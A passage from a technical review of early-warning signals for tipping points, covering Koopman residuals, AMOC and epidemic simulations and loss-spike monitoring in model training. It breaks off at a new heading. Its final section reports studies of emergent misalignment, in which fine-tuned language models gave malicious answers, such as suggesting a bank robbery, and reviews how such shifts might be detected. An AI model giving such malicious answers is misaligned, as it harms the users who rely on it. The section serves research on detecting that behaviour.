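Miyauchi, Ikeda and Kawahara (2025), in *Generalized Stochastic Resilience for Early Warning Signals Based on Koopman Operator*, proposed using the errors of a Koopman fit as the warning, much as Wang, Ying and Kanamori later did for grokking. Let g be the vector of observables, K the true operator, and Kₘ an approximation that keeps only m eigenfunctions. Their residual is

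residual² = average of ‖g(x′) − Kₘg(x)‖²

which splits into a model error and noise, as the residual of a single eigenfunction does:

residual² = ‖Kg − Kₘg‖² + variance of g(x′) for a given x

The model error here is called the truncation error, because it comes from patterns that the approximation leaves out.

Miyauchi and colleagues argue that both parts of the residual, the truncation error and the noise, grow as a system loses stability. As the system approaches the tipping point, the omitted patterns decay more slowly and add more to the truncation error. At the tipping point, a continuous spectrum appears that a finite list of eigenvalues cannot reproduce. They calculate the noise part for each eigenfunction as σ²/(1 − λ²), which grows without limit as λ² approaches 1. They conclude that the residual becomes infinite at the tipping point.

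The argument about noise is doubtful. The noise part of the residual comes from only one step from a known state, while σ²/(1 − λ²) includes the effects of noise from all earlier steps. In the example with z, a fit that includes z predicts everything except the newest noise, so residual² equals σ² whether λ is 0.5 or 0.99. Residual² grows with λ only if the fit leaves out z, and then it equals the ordinary variance. The version that Miyauchi and colleagues calculate in practice divides each eigenfunction's squared error by its average squared size. For z this gives 1 − λ², which falls from 0.75 at λ = 0.5 to 0.02 at λ = 0.99.

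There is better reason to expect the error to rise if the system is nonlinear. Near the tipping point, larger fluctuations carry the system farther from its resting point, where effects missing from the dictionary matter more. If a squared term is missing, the variance of the error grows roughly as V², or about sixteenfold between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The strength of the warning then depends on which terms the dictionary omits.

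Miyauchi and colleagues compared the residual with variance, correlation, the largest DMD eigenvalue and a deep-learning classifier trained on simulated tipping points. They scored each indicator by how consistently it rose over time in records that ended in tipping and in records that did not. Some versions of the residual used a kernel, a formula for the similarity between two states, in place of a large dictionary.

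| Data | Indicators that worked best |
|---|---|
| Simulated fold | Several separated the two groups clearly |
| Simulated Hopf bifurcation | Variance, and the residual with a Laplacian kernel |
| Heat-driven sound waves in a laboratory | Correlation |
| Past climate shifts | Residual with a Laplacian kernel |
| Oxygen loss in the eastern Mediterranean | Deep-learning classifier |

No method was best in every case, but the residual did fairly well on all five datasets with two of the kernels and needed no training on other systems. In a simulated fold, measurement noise badly weakened the variance and the correlation as warning signs, but not the residual.

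The method's main practical weakness is that it needs a lot of data. Miyauchi and colleagues tried windows of 1,500 to 10,000 points, far more than most climate records contain. For the two records of past environments, they filled in extra points with smooth curves, which they admit can create false correlations. They also chose the settings of two kernels to minimize the residual in the first window, which makes the residual more likely to rise later even in a system that stays stable.

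### Adding the changing conditions to the fit

An August 2026 study extended the residual to rate-induced tipping by adding a control variable and its products with the state observables to the dictionary. The control variable is a measured outside condition, such as a harvesting rate or a flow of fresh water.

The distance between the system and its moving resting point shrinks mainly because the system is stable and grows mainly because the resting point moves. The study proves that if the fit captures the effect of stability but misses part of the effect of the motion, the missing part sets a minimum for the residual, apart from higher-order errors. When the fit includes the control variable, a large residual is meant to show that the system no longer responds to its conditions as the fit predicts.

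However, the residual does not always rise in rate-induced tipping. In the example with x and u, the dictionary {1, x, u} is exact, so the residual is zero at every speed, even when x trails so far behind that a real system would tip. The study gives this counterexample and concludes that the residual detects only the motion that the model fails to capture. Improving the dictionary could therefore weaken the warning.

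The study tested the method on four simple models and on a simplified model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Enough fresh water in the North Atlantic can stop the sinking. The AMOC model divides the ocean into a few boxes and tracks the amount of salt in two of them.

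| System | Type of tipping | Runs that tip | Comparison runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested population | Loss of stability | Harvesting rises past the limit of 0.26 to 0.27 | Harvesting stops at 0.25 |
| Consumers and their food | Loss of stability | Attack rate rises past 15.69 to 17 | Attack rate stops at 14.38 |
| One-variable fold model | Rate-induced | Speed of change 1.25 | Speed 0.625 |
| Oscillator with a moving center | Rate-induced | Speed 0.10 | Speed 0.05 |
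| AMOC box model | Loss of stability | Fresh water rises past 0.424 to 0.474 | Fresh water stops at 0.374 |
| AMOC box model | Rate-induced | Speed 0.017 | Speed 0.005 |

For the first two models, the study simulated 50 runs of each kind. Koopman indicators generally had a higher AUROC than correlation and variance for both types of tipping, and the version with a control variable did best for rate-induced tipping.

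The one-variable model shows why the older indicators fail there. Its resting point is equally stable at every value of the control variable, so no slowing can occur. Without noise, the model tips only above a critical speed of 4/3. The runs that tip used a slightly lower speed, 1.25, so noise must also have contributed to the tipping.

The rate-induced tests were also easier than they look. The control variable changed faster in the runs that tipped, and the new method used that variable as an input, while correlation and variance did not. Measuring how fast the control variable changed would have been enough to separate the runs that tipped from those that didn't, without fitting anything. A fairer test would change the control variable at the same speed in every run and measure how well each method predicts which runs tip because of their starting states or random disturbances.

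The study also reports correct warnings in recorded data, including data on cyanobacteria under increasing light, plant cells running out of oxygen, a physical model of human vocal folds, and the end of an ice-free period on Earth. For power grids, it used 565 seconds of frequency readings, taken 20 times per second before the August 1996 blackout in the western United States. All these records end in a transition, so estimating a false-alarm rate would also require records of similar systems that stayed stable. A grid operator would need to know how often the residual rises on ordinary days.

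### Two collapses in ten climate runs

The most realistic test in the August study used ten simulations from a NASA climate model, all with the same mid-range emissions scenario. The AMOC became very weak in two of them. Correlation varied widely between runs and did not rise consistently before they separated. Variance did somewhat better. The residual with a control variable rose earlier and more strongly in the two runs that tipped, and increased markedly around 2150. This residual worked best with observables learned by a neural network.

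The control variable was the amount of sea ice passing through the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. An earlier analysis of the same simulations had linked this ice to the weakening, so the choice benefited from hindsight. When the study instead used the depth of surface mixing in four other ocean regions, some of these variables separated the runs less clearly. The study also left an obvious baseline, the ice flow itself, out of its comparison of indicators.

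With two tipping runs out of ten, a random score would have a 1 in 45 chance of ranking those two highest. Ranking them highest would be reasonable evidence for a single indicator chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence when the dictionary and control variable were chosen from several. The neural network that produced the observables was also trained only on the first window of data, so its errors may grow simply because the ocean enters unfamiliar states, dangerous or not.

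The study acknowledges that a rising residual can be hard to interpret without non-tipping runs for comparison. Climate scientists can produce such runs in a model, but not for the real Atlantic.

The eigenvalues are even harder to interpret because two of the study's results seem to conflict. The eigenvalues were closer to the unit circle overall in the tipping runs, which the study interprets as weaker stability. But the slowest pattern lasted longer in the runs that did not tip, so its eigenvalue was closer to the circle in those runs. For example, a pattern that shrinks to 37 percent of its strength in 10 years has a yearly eigenvalue of 0.905, while one that takes 50 years to shrink that much has a yearly eigenvalue of 0.980.

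The two results can both be true, since one describes all the eigenvalues and the other only the slowest. The study attributes the long-lasting pattern to the circulation's eventual recovery, but in sliding windows the slowest patterns of the tipping runs moved closer to the stability boundary. A slow pattern could therefore indicate either collapse or recovery, and someone watching a new run would have to know in advance which interpretation to use.

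*Devicing early-warning signals using linear response* (Santos Gutierrez, 2026) reports a simpler result from Veros, another ocean model. The spectral gap, which is the distance between the eigenvalue of the unchanging pattern and the next eigenvalue, narrowed before abrupt transitions.

### An eigenvalue alarm with rules fixed in advance

*Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) tests eigenvalues under stricter conditions. It fits a linear model to the simulated Atlantic circulation at different depths, using only past data. The model includes hidden memory variables, which serve a similar purpose to delay coordinates. The warning signal is the fitted eigenvalue closest to 1.

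The main simulation covered 4,400 years, with the supply of fresh water slowly rising and then falling. The AMOC collapsed in year 1758. Correlation and variance fell as the collapse approached, so an alarm based on critical slowing down would have failed. An indicator based on the physics of salt transport gave 29 years of warning, but its alarm rule had already flagged and then dropped 45 earlier turning points.

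Herrera-Marín's original alarm rule, written down before the test, also gave no valid warning. He then fitted the model with 24 different settings and calculated the share of fits whose eigenvalue exceeded a threshold. Averaged over the previous 50 years, this share rose above 0.46 in year 1681 and stayed there, which would have given 77 years of warning. But he devised this second rule after seeing the data, and the 0.46 cutoff was just above 0.45, the highest value in the stable part of the simulation.

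He therefore kept the new rule unchanged and applied it to the second half of the simulation, where the circulation recovers, but it failed. The rule raised four alarms, which covered 45 percent of the period, but none was active at the official date of the recovery. One had ended 12 years earlier, after lasting more than six centuries. Herrera-Marín points out that this alarm was still active when the circulation first began to change, but he chose that alternative date after the test.

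He then fixed the rules for nine more simulations before looking at their data.

| Simulations | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse under rising emissions | 4 | Warnings 8, 10, 34 and 35 years ahead |
| Collapse under constant conditions, caused by random variation | 3 | No warnings |
| No collapse | 3 | No false alarms in about 1,400 years |

The third row includes the control run that he used to set the thresholds. The four successes are encouraging, but they are not fully independent, because two of the runs were identical until after the alarm and the same alarm is counted twice. All the runs with rising emissions collapsed, so the emissions scenario alone would also have been enough to tell them apart from the runs that didn't collapse.

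The three missed collapses had short records of a single number, the strength of the circulation, and one of these records was too short to test. When Herrera-Marín reduced the data from the main simulation to this number, the 77-year warning disappeared too, which suggests that much of the signal came from differences between depths.

### What counts as a successful warning

Du Plessis and colleagues want every warning to come with a time limit, and an alarm that lasts for centuries shows why. Nobody can test a forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified time, but a forecast that it will tip within 20 years can be checked, and it lets a decision-maker weigh acting against waiting. If an action has no downside, no warning is needed to justify it.

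They also caution that the AUROC can be misleading when tipping is rare. Suppose a warning method raises an alarm in 90 percent of tipping runs and 5 percent of the others. If half of all runs tip, about 95 percent of the alarms are correct. If only one run in 100 tips, about 15 percent of the alarms are correct. The simulated tests above often use equal numbers of tipping and stable runs, so their scores do not show what share of alarms would be correct in normal operation.

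### Learning from thousands of simulated epidemics

A simulation that takes little compute can be run many times for comparison, which is impossible with a real ocean. Leon (2026), in *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention*, simulated 10,200 epidemics, each starting with one infected person in a population of 500. He chose settings near the boundary between containment and a major outbreak. The disease infected at most 2.4 percent of the population in 4,825 runs and at least 59 percent in the other 5,375.

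A neural network learned to summarize five days of population counts in six numbers that evolve almost linearly. It also learned, from completed runs, to estimate the probability of a major outbreak. On test data, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.956 for individual five-day windows and 0.998 when Leon used only the last window of each run. The second figure may be too favorable because major outbreaks had more time to become obvious. The number of windows per run implies that the last window ended on day 12 for major outbreaks but usually earlier for contained ones.

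A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did even better, with an AUROC of 0.9999. Its inputs included counts of infections as well as results from the Koopman model. The Koopman inputs had an importance of 0.22, and the counts of infected people had an importance of 0.24. Leon does not report how well the forest does without the Koopman inputs, or how well the number of infected people works alone.

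The test runs were also far from independent. Leon used the same 200 random seeds with each of 51 almost identical settings, and the seed determines everyone's home, everyone's daily route and who is infected first. If he never split a seed's runs between the training and test data, his 1,530 test runs represent only 30 different populations. Otherwise, the training data contained near copies of the test runs.

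Leon also searched for small interventions that could prevent simulated outbreaks. He used the random forest to pick out risky runs, then repeatedly reran them with one person kept at home for one day to find whom to isolate and when. This prevented the outbreak in four of the six examples he presents. In one, isolating one person on day 4 reduced the final share infected from 65 to 0.2 percent. In another, it only delayed the peak from day 46 to day 73.

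### Possible control variables in training

None of these studies covers neural network training, so the following is inference. The most obvious control variables would be the learning rate, the share of each kind of data in the training mix, and the weights of the parts of the reward. Raising the learning rate slowly could make a run unstable, while changing the data or reward quickly could make the network lag behind the change. Unlike climate scientists, engineers usually know the planned changes in advance, and they can restart a saved copy and make the same change at half the speed for comparison. A useful residual would have to predict trouble better than the size and speed of the planned change do. Even then, it would miss any condition that nobody records, such as a flaw in the reward that the network has just begun to exploit.

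## Warnings of loss spikes and collapse in training runs

Engineers already monitor training runs without Koopman methods, mostly for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss that may pass within a few steps or end in divergence. To be useful, a Koopman monitor would have to warn of spikes earlier or more reliably than quantities that any run can log, such as the loss and the sizes of the gradient and the weights. It would also have to account for the many healthy runs that train right at the limit of stability.

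### The edge of stability

Each step of gradient descent multiplies an error along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h exceeds 2/η, this factor falls below −1 and the error grows, so classical theory recommends keeping the curvature below 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with a fixed learning rate, using all the training data at every step, and found that the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. They called this regime the edge of stability.

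*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) describes a three-layer image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.5, which puts the limit on curvature at 4. Its largest curvature rose to about 4 and stayed near it. At a curvature of 3.9, each step multiplies a disturbance by −0.95, so the disturbance shrinks to 8 percent of its size in 50 steps. At 4.1 the factor is −1.05, and the disturbance grows 11-fold in the same number of steps. A healthy run drifts back and forth across this limit, so an alarm that went off whenever an eigenvalue left the unit circle would go off repeatedly during ordinary training.

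Litman also explains what drives runs to the limit. A step of length d changes the loss by

−(d²/2)(2/η − r)

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. If we add up all the steps, the sum of d²(2/η − r) is twice the total fall in the loss, and the loss can fall only so far. Suppose it falls by 2 in a run whose squared step lengths add up to 100. With a learning rate of 0.5, the average curvature, weighted by squared step length, must then be 3.96. The more the weights keep moving, the closer this average gets to 4. Only a run that settles early can stay well below the limit.

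### How oscillations correct themselves

The single weight with a constant curvature of 20.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 also had a factor of −1.05, and it diverged. If the slope of the loss is instead 20.5 tanh(w), the curvature is still 20.5 at the target but lower farther away. The factor near the target is still −1.05, but the oscillation stops growing at about ±0.27. A DMD fit to the early growth gives nearly the same eigenvalue in both cases, although only one diverges. A fit to the settled oscillation gives exactly −1.

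In a network, the curvature also changes as the weights move. In 2023, Alex Damian and colleagues described how this change keeps training near the limit, and called the process self-stabilization. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models it with three quantities: a slowly moving center, the direction in which the weights jump back and forth, and the distance x they jump to either side. If the center has loss L and curvature h, the average loss at the two ends of the jump is about L + hx²/2. Gradient descent therefore pushes the center toward weights with lower curvature, and the push grows with x. Once h drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, the push weakens, and ordinary training raises the curvature again.

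This correction takes time to start. If each step multiplies the oscillation by −1.05, an oscillation of 0.000001 needs 189 steps to reach 0.01, and the curvature can climb further past the limit in the meantime. Loss spikes are common when a run first reaches the edge. One of Marion's remedies is to begin with a larger oscillation. Starting from 0.0001, it would reach 0.01 in 94 steps.

The delay leaves some time for a warning. But an oscillation this small is hard to see in recorded weights, especially when random batches add noise. An engineer can instead estimate the largest curvature directly, using repeated calculations that each take about as much compute as one gradient. The eigenvalue is 1 minus the learning rate times this curvature, so no Koopman fit is needed.

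Acting on false alarms also has a drawback, because lowering the learning rate every time training crosses the edge of stability would change what the network learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks until it reached the edge, then continued from the same weights with either the original learning rate or half of it. The network learned mislabeled and artificially exaggerated images faster at the original rate, but learned typical images and those near the boundary between the classes faster at half the rate.

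### Spikes caused by the optimizer's memory

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links this average to seven loss spikes in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each spike, the average in some parts of the network shrank to about 0.999 of its previous value at each step. Adam's default setting reduces the contribution of old gradients at this same rate, so the new gradients must have been adding almost nothing.

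At that rate the average halves every 693 steps, and the step that Adam takes for a given gradient doubles every 1,386 steps. A stable direction can then become unstable even though its curvature has not changed. In the 10-million-parameter run, sustained periods above a stability threshold matched all seven spikes. This is encouraging for alarms based on stability and suggests that they should ignore brief crossings, but a match within one run does not establish the false-alarm rate for other runs. Making the average decay faster reduced the number of spikes in both this model and a 187-million-parameter language model, so there may also be less need for a warning.

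### Twenty-three spikes in a small transformer

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) compared 21 warning signals on the same spikes. They trained two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, a task that produces slingshot spikes. These abrupt but recoverable jumps in loss occur mostly in networks that grok. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that other researchers have traced slingshot spikes to numerical errors in the gradient of the usual classification loss. Accuracy on new examples often improves around a slingshot spike, so a warning of one does not necessarily indicate harm.

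The comparison worked as follows.

1. Train 32 networks for 8,000 updates each, eight for each of four combinations of settings. Use half of the runs to choose the alarm rules and the other half to test them.
2. Label a spike when the loss over the next 10 updates, averaged on a log scale, is more than ten times the median of the previous 200. If the loss has been very noisy, require a larger jump.
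3. For each signal, choose the input and threshold that catch the most spikes in the first half of the runs, with at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates.
4. Apply these rules unchanged to the other half. A rule catches a spike if it raises an alarm in the 500 updates before it.

Karlov and Kravatskiy's own signal estimates the dimension of the recent loss curve. They take 500 successive values of the log loss and form delay vectors of 20 values each. They then measure the distance from each vector to its 20 nearest neighbors, skipping vectors that share any of the same values. If the vectors lie along a curve, doubling the search distance finds about twice as many neighbors, and if they lie on a surface, it finds four times as many. The estimate is

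dimension = (n(k − 1) − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ/rⱼ)

where n is the number of vectors, k is 20 and rⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbor. The sum runs over all vectors and, for each, over its k − 1 nearest neighbors. A low estimate means that the loss has been following a simple pattern, and the rule raises an alarm at about 6.3 or below.

Roughness is much easier to calculate. It is the standard deviation of the changes from one log loss to the next, divided by the standard deviation of the log loss. The alarm goes off when roughness is low. The table shows these two signals and seven of the others.

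| Signal | Recorded quantity | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 updates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of successive values, trend removed | Weight norm | 23 of 23 | 2.34 | 0.951 |
| Lowest recent value | Loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Roughness | Loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Dimension estimate | Loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Lowest recent value | Gradient norm | 22 of 23 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
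| Spectral entropy | Loss | 21 of 23 | 2.02 | 0.962 |
| Highest recent value | Size of the updates | 15 of 23 | 2.34 | 0.788 |
| Lowest recent value | Weight norm | 14 of 23 | 3.40 | 0.716 |
| Highest recent value | Attention scores | 4 of 23 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

The dimension estimate missed one spike that roughness caught. One spike is too few to show that roughness is better, but the result gives no reason to use the dimension estimate, which is more complicated to calculate. Even the lowest recent loss caught every spike. The numerical errors may explain this, because when a network is almost certain of the right answers, its loss and gradients are tiny and rounding matters more.

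None of the 21 signals was a Koopman eigenvalue or residual, but roughness is closely related to the simplest Koopman fit. If a signal fluctuates around a steady level and its successive values have correlation ρ, its roughness is √(2(1 − ρ)). A DMD fit to the same signal, with the mean removed, has eigenvalue ρ. A roughness of 0.45 therefore corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.9. As roughness falls, the eigenvalue rises toward 1, which is the usual sign of critical slowing down.

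A one-variable DMD alarm would thus probably have done about as well as roughness. A larger fit with delays or several measurements would have to do better to justify the effort, and since all 23 spikes were already caught, it could only reduce false alarms or give earlier warnings. The roughness alarm also may not detect a loss of stability. A steep trend within the window lowers roughness too, so the alarm may simply respond to a fast drop in the training loss.

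The published results do not show how early each signal's warning came. The rules checked the run every 50 updates, and an alarm just before a spike counted as much as one 500 updates ahead. Howe points out that a rule can rank cases perfectly even if it only detects an event while it is happening.

### False alarms in a long run

A rate of 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates amounts to 244 over a million updates. The published rates imply that the roughness rule raised about 23 false alarms in the test runs, or one for every real spike. In a run where spikes are rarer, there would be more false alarms per real spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, counts 105 spike episodes in training a 32-billion-parameter model for 1.1 million steps. At the same rate, the rule would raise 268 false alarms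 in that run. Even if it caught every spike, only 28 percent of its alarms would be correct.

Whether this false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what is done after each alarm. If the run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and returned to the latest one after each false alarm, it would repeat 125 steps per alarm on average, adding about 3 percent to the training over a million updates. Saving an extra checkpoint at each alarm would take much less computation, but asking an engineer to investigate each one would soon become impractical.

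These figures assume that the false-alarm rate would stay the same in a much larger model, but another of Karlov and Kravatskiy's experiments gives reason to doubt that. They used the dimension estimate of the weight norm to detect deliberate changes to training, such as freezing layers, removing weights or cutting the learning rate. On new runs of the image classifier they had used to set the threshold, it detected 27 of 28 strong changes with no false alarms. When they varied the time of the change, it detected only 19 of 30 and raised alarms in 5 of 10 unchanged runs. The average size of the step-to-step changes in the weight norm detected all 30, with no false alarms.

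On ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, the same rule detected all six runs with frozen layers but missed removed weights and lower learning rates. Karlov and Kravatskiy also fitted a detector to one digit classifier and applied it unchanged in ten other settings. It detected 26 of 87 changes, with false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs. A simpler statistic, the spread of the weight norm around its trend, detected 85 of 87, with false alarms in 9 of 58. All of these detectors identified changes after they happened, which is easier than predicting them. A Koopman threshold might transfer better or worse, but an engineer could not assume that it would work in a new setting.

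### Counting spikes in large runs

A large run needs a definition of a spike that still works as the loss falls. For *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, the K2 Team compared each loss with the recent past:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × recent typical deviation)

The recent past is a window of about 1 percent of the run, and the typical deviation is the median distance from the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes this distance comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is bell-shaped. A spike is any step with z above 5. For example, if the median is 0.90 and the typical deviation is 0.01, a step counts as a spike if its loss exceeds about 0.974.

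The team used the same score for the K2-Horizon models. An episode starts at the first step with z above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The team also counted spikes on discarded branches, the stretches of training it abandoned by going back to a checkpoint. In the table, a rollback is a return to a checkpoint more than 250 steps earlier.

| Model | Steps | Episodes in the final run | Episodes on discarded branches | Share in the first 40% of training | Rollbacks |
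|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. Among the K2-Horizon models, only the smallest had spikes similarly concentrated early in training. Its learning rate gradually fell, like K2-V2's, while the other models' rates stayed at their peak. The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate explains the later spikes. If so, a monitor would need to account for the learning rate schedule when estimating how likely a spike is.

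Most spikes did little visible harm. Half of the episodes in the largest model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. In K2-V2's training, wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance. The team rolled back only for those and ignored narrow ones. A useful warning would therefore have to predict which spikes will last, and a count of all episodes with z above 5 does not measure that.

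The alarm for the largest K2-Horizon model used only the loss. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the last 35 minutes of losses for ten successive steps that all exceeded 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The team had to adjust these fixed thresholds whenever the normal range of the loss changed. The program reacted to spikes and did not forecast them, but frequent checkpoints meant that fairly little training was lost by waiting for a spike to occur.

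### Spikes that return

A spike depends on both the training data and the state of the network. The K2 Team trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models on the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller model had almost five times as many episodes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* cites an earlier experiment in which restarting from other checkpoints and replaying the batches around a spike did not reproduce it.

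Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the program restarted the run from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. When engineers went back to step 196,000 instead, the run passed this point without a spike. More spikes followed near step 200,520, where the program restarted the run more than forty times from the same checkpoint before a longer rollback got it past that point.

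The repeated failures suggest that the network was already vulnerable at step 199,500, when its loss still looked normal. A monitor that read the weights and the optimizer's memory would have had about 38 steps to detect this. However, one of the six attempts avoided the spike, so even a perfect reading of that state might have shown only that a spike was highly likely.

The gradient norm gave less warning than this. The K2 Team estimated how the chance of a spike depended on the norm over earlier steps, controlling for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last spike and the last restart. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect.

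Even the late signal is weak. In phase 1, a spike began at roughly one step in 1,000. With a gradient norm two standard deviations above normal, the chance of a spike beginning at the next step would be about 3.6 in 1,000, so an alarm at that level would usually be false for that step. The K2 Team also points out that the gradient norm rises so close to the spike that the rise may be part of the spike.

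This result seems to conflict with the one from the small transformers, where an alarm based on the lowest recent gradient norm caught 22 of 23 spikes, but the two studies tested for different patterns over different periods. The K2 Team's analysis used the norm of the whole network, which can hide a decline limited to a few layers, like the one that precedes some Adam spikes. The K2-Horizon models also used a setting that, without new gradients, halves Adam's running average in 13.5 steps, compared with 693 at the default. If the same mechanism caused their spikes, it would have left much less time for a warning.

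The K2 Team has released the training logs of all six models, which together had more than 1,300 spike episodes. Researchers could choose a Koopman fit and its threshold on one model's logs and test them unchanged on another's. The pairs of models trained on the same batches would help separate the effects of the data and the network.

### Disturbing a run on purpose

Researchers can disturb a training run before it fails and observe whether it recovers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* with StabilityBench, a system that makes controlled changes to training. They disturbed 2,400 runs that used one of four reinforcement-learning algorithms to train agents to move simulated robots, and 900 runs that trained GPT-2 language models with 124 to 774 million parameters.

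The disturbances included multiplying the learning rate by 10 for 10 steps, adding small random numbers to the weights, corrupting 5 percent of the text tokens and reversing the sign of 10 percent of the gradients. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a single burst of high learning rate made PPO collapse permanently. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, recovered, although all three had earned similar rewards beforehand. PPO's agents had looked more stable than A2C's on CartPole, but that measurement concerned the agent's behavior in its environment, which can be stable even when its training is fragile.

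To look for signs of collapse, Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on records of undisturbed runs, including their losses, gradients and optimizer statistics. The network compresses these records into a short list of numbers called the meta-state. They measured how far the meta-state moved after a disturbance and compared this distance with the intensity of short-term swings in performance.

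| Disturbance | Steps to recover | Movement of the meta-state | Intensity of short-term swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of high learning rate | No delay observed | 3.22 | 5.01 |
| Noise in the weights | No delay observed | 3.60 | 6.98 |
| Reversed gradients | 113 | 8.35 | 219.30 |

Zhang and colleagues report that large movements of the meta-state came before collapse. In these results, though, the simpler measure of short-term swings distinguishes reversed gradients from the other disturbances much more clearly. Reversing the gradients made the swings at least 31 times as intense as the other disturbances did, but moved the meta-state only 2.3 to 2.6 times as far. The recovery time of 113 steps also suggests that performance returned to normal afterward, so this is a poor example of irreversible collapse.

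The researchers state that they established the order of events in retrospect, "rather than by forecasting future failure during training." They knew when each run had collapsed and examined a fixed window before that point, which nobody could locate during a live run. The meta-state may also have reacted to the disturbance that the researchers introduced at a known time. Showing that it can forecast collapse would require a threshold set in advance, a count of false alarms, and runs that fail without an artificial disturbance.

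The disturbances themselves may be more useful to an engineer than the meta-state. The engineer can copy a run, add a little noise to the copy's weights, train both on the same batches, and measure directly whether the difference between them grows or shrinks. This measurement is close to what a Koopman eigenvalue is supposed to estimate, and the test doesn't require a dictionary. The test does use extra computation, and a result from one point in training does not hold for the whole run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, runs often recovered from disturbances in the first 30 percent of training, while disturbances after the 70 percent mark frequently caused permanent collapse.

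## Sudden changes of behavior during fine-tuning

A training run without any loss spikes can still produce a model that behaves badly. The clearest examples come from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

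*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when an automatic grader rewarded wrong answers.

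### Sharp in some runs, gradual in others

Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in 2025, after reproducing the effect in small models. In their simplest setup they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small set of added weights that can push a layer's output in just one direction, while the original weights stayed fixed. To find sudden turns in the adapter's path, they compared its weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and later:

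turn(t) = cos(v(t+5) − v(t), v(t−5) − v(t))

The result is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse completely. Calculating it for step t requires the weights from step t + 5, so the turn could only be detected five steps late, even if it coincided exactly with the onset of misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this measurement on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw one sudden turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the changes in misalignment. In later phases, the adapter's path oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradient, which had spiked in Turner and colleagues' experiments, was not a reliable signal either.

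Rao and colleagues first found that five training steps on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and that further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10 at about eight checkpoints per run. In one run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the two copies scored almost the same until step 8 of 40, and then the scores of the copy trained on insecure code worsened sharply. By step 8, that copy had already learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task.

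Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 misaligned, and did so earlier in training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more gradual pattern in Qwen and Phi-4 models, with misalignment rising steadily in most runs as the training loss fell.

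### How a threshold creates a jump

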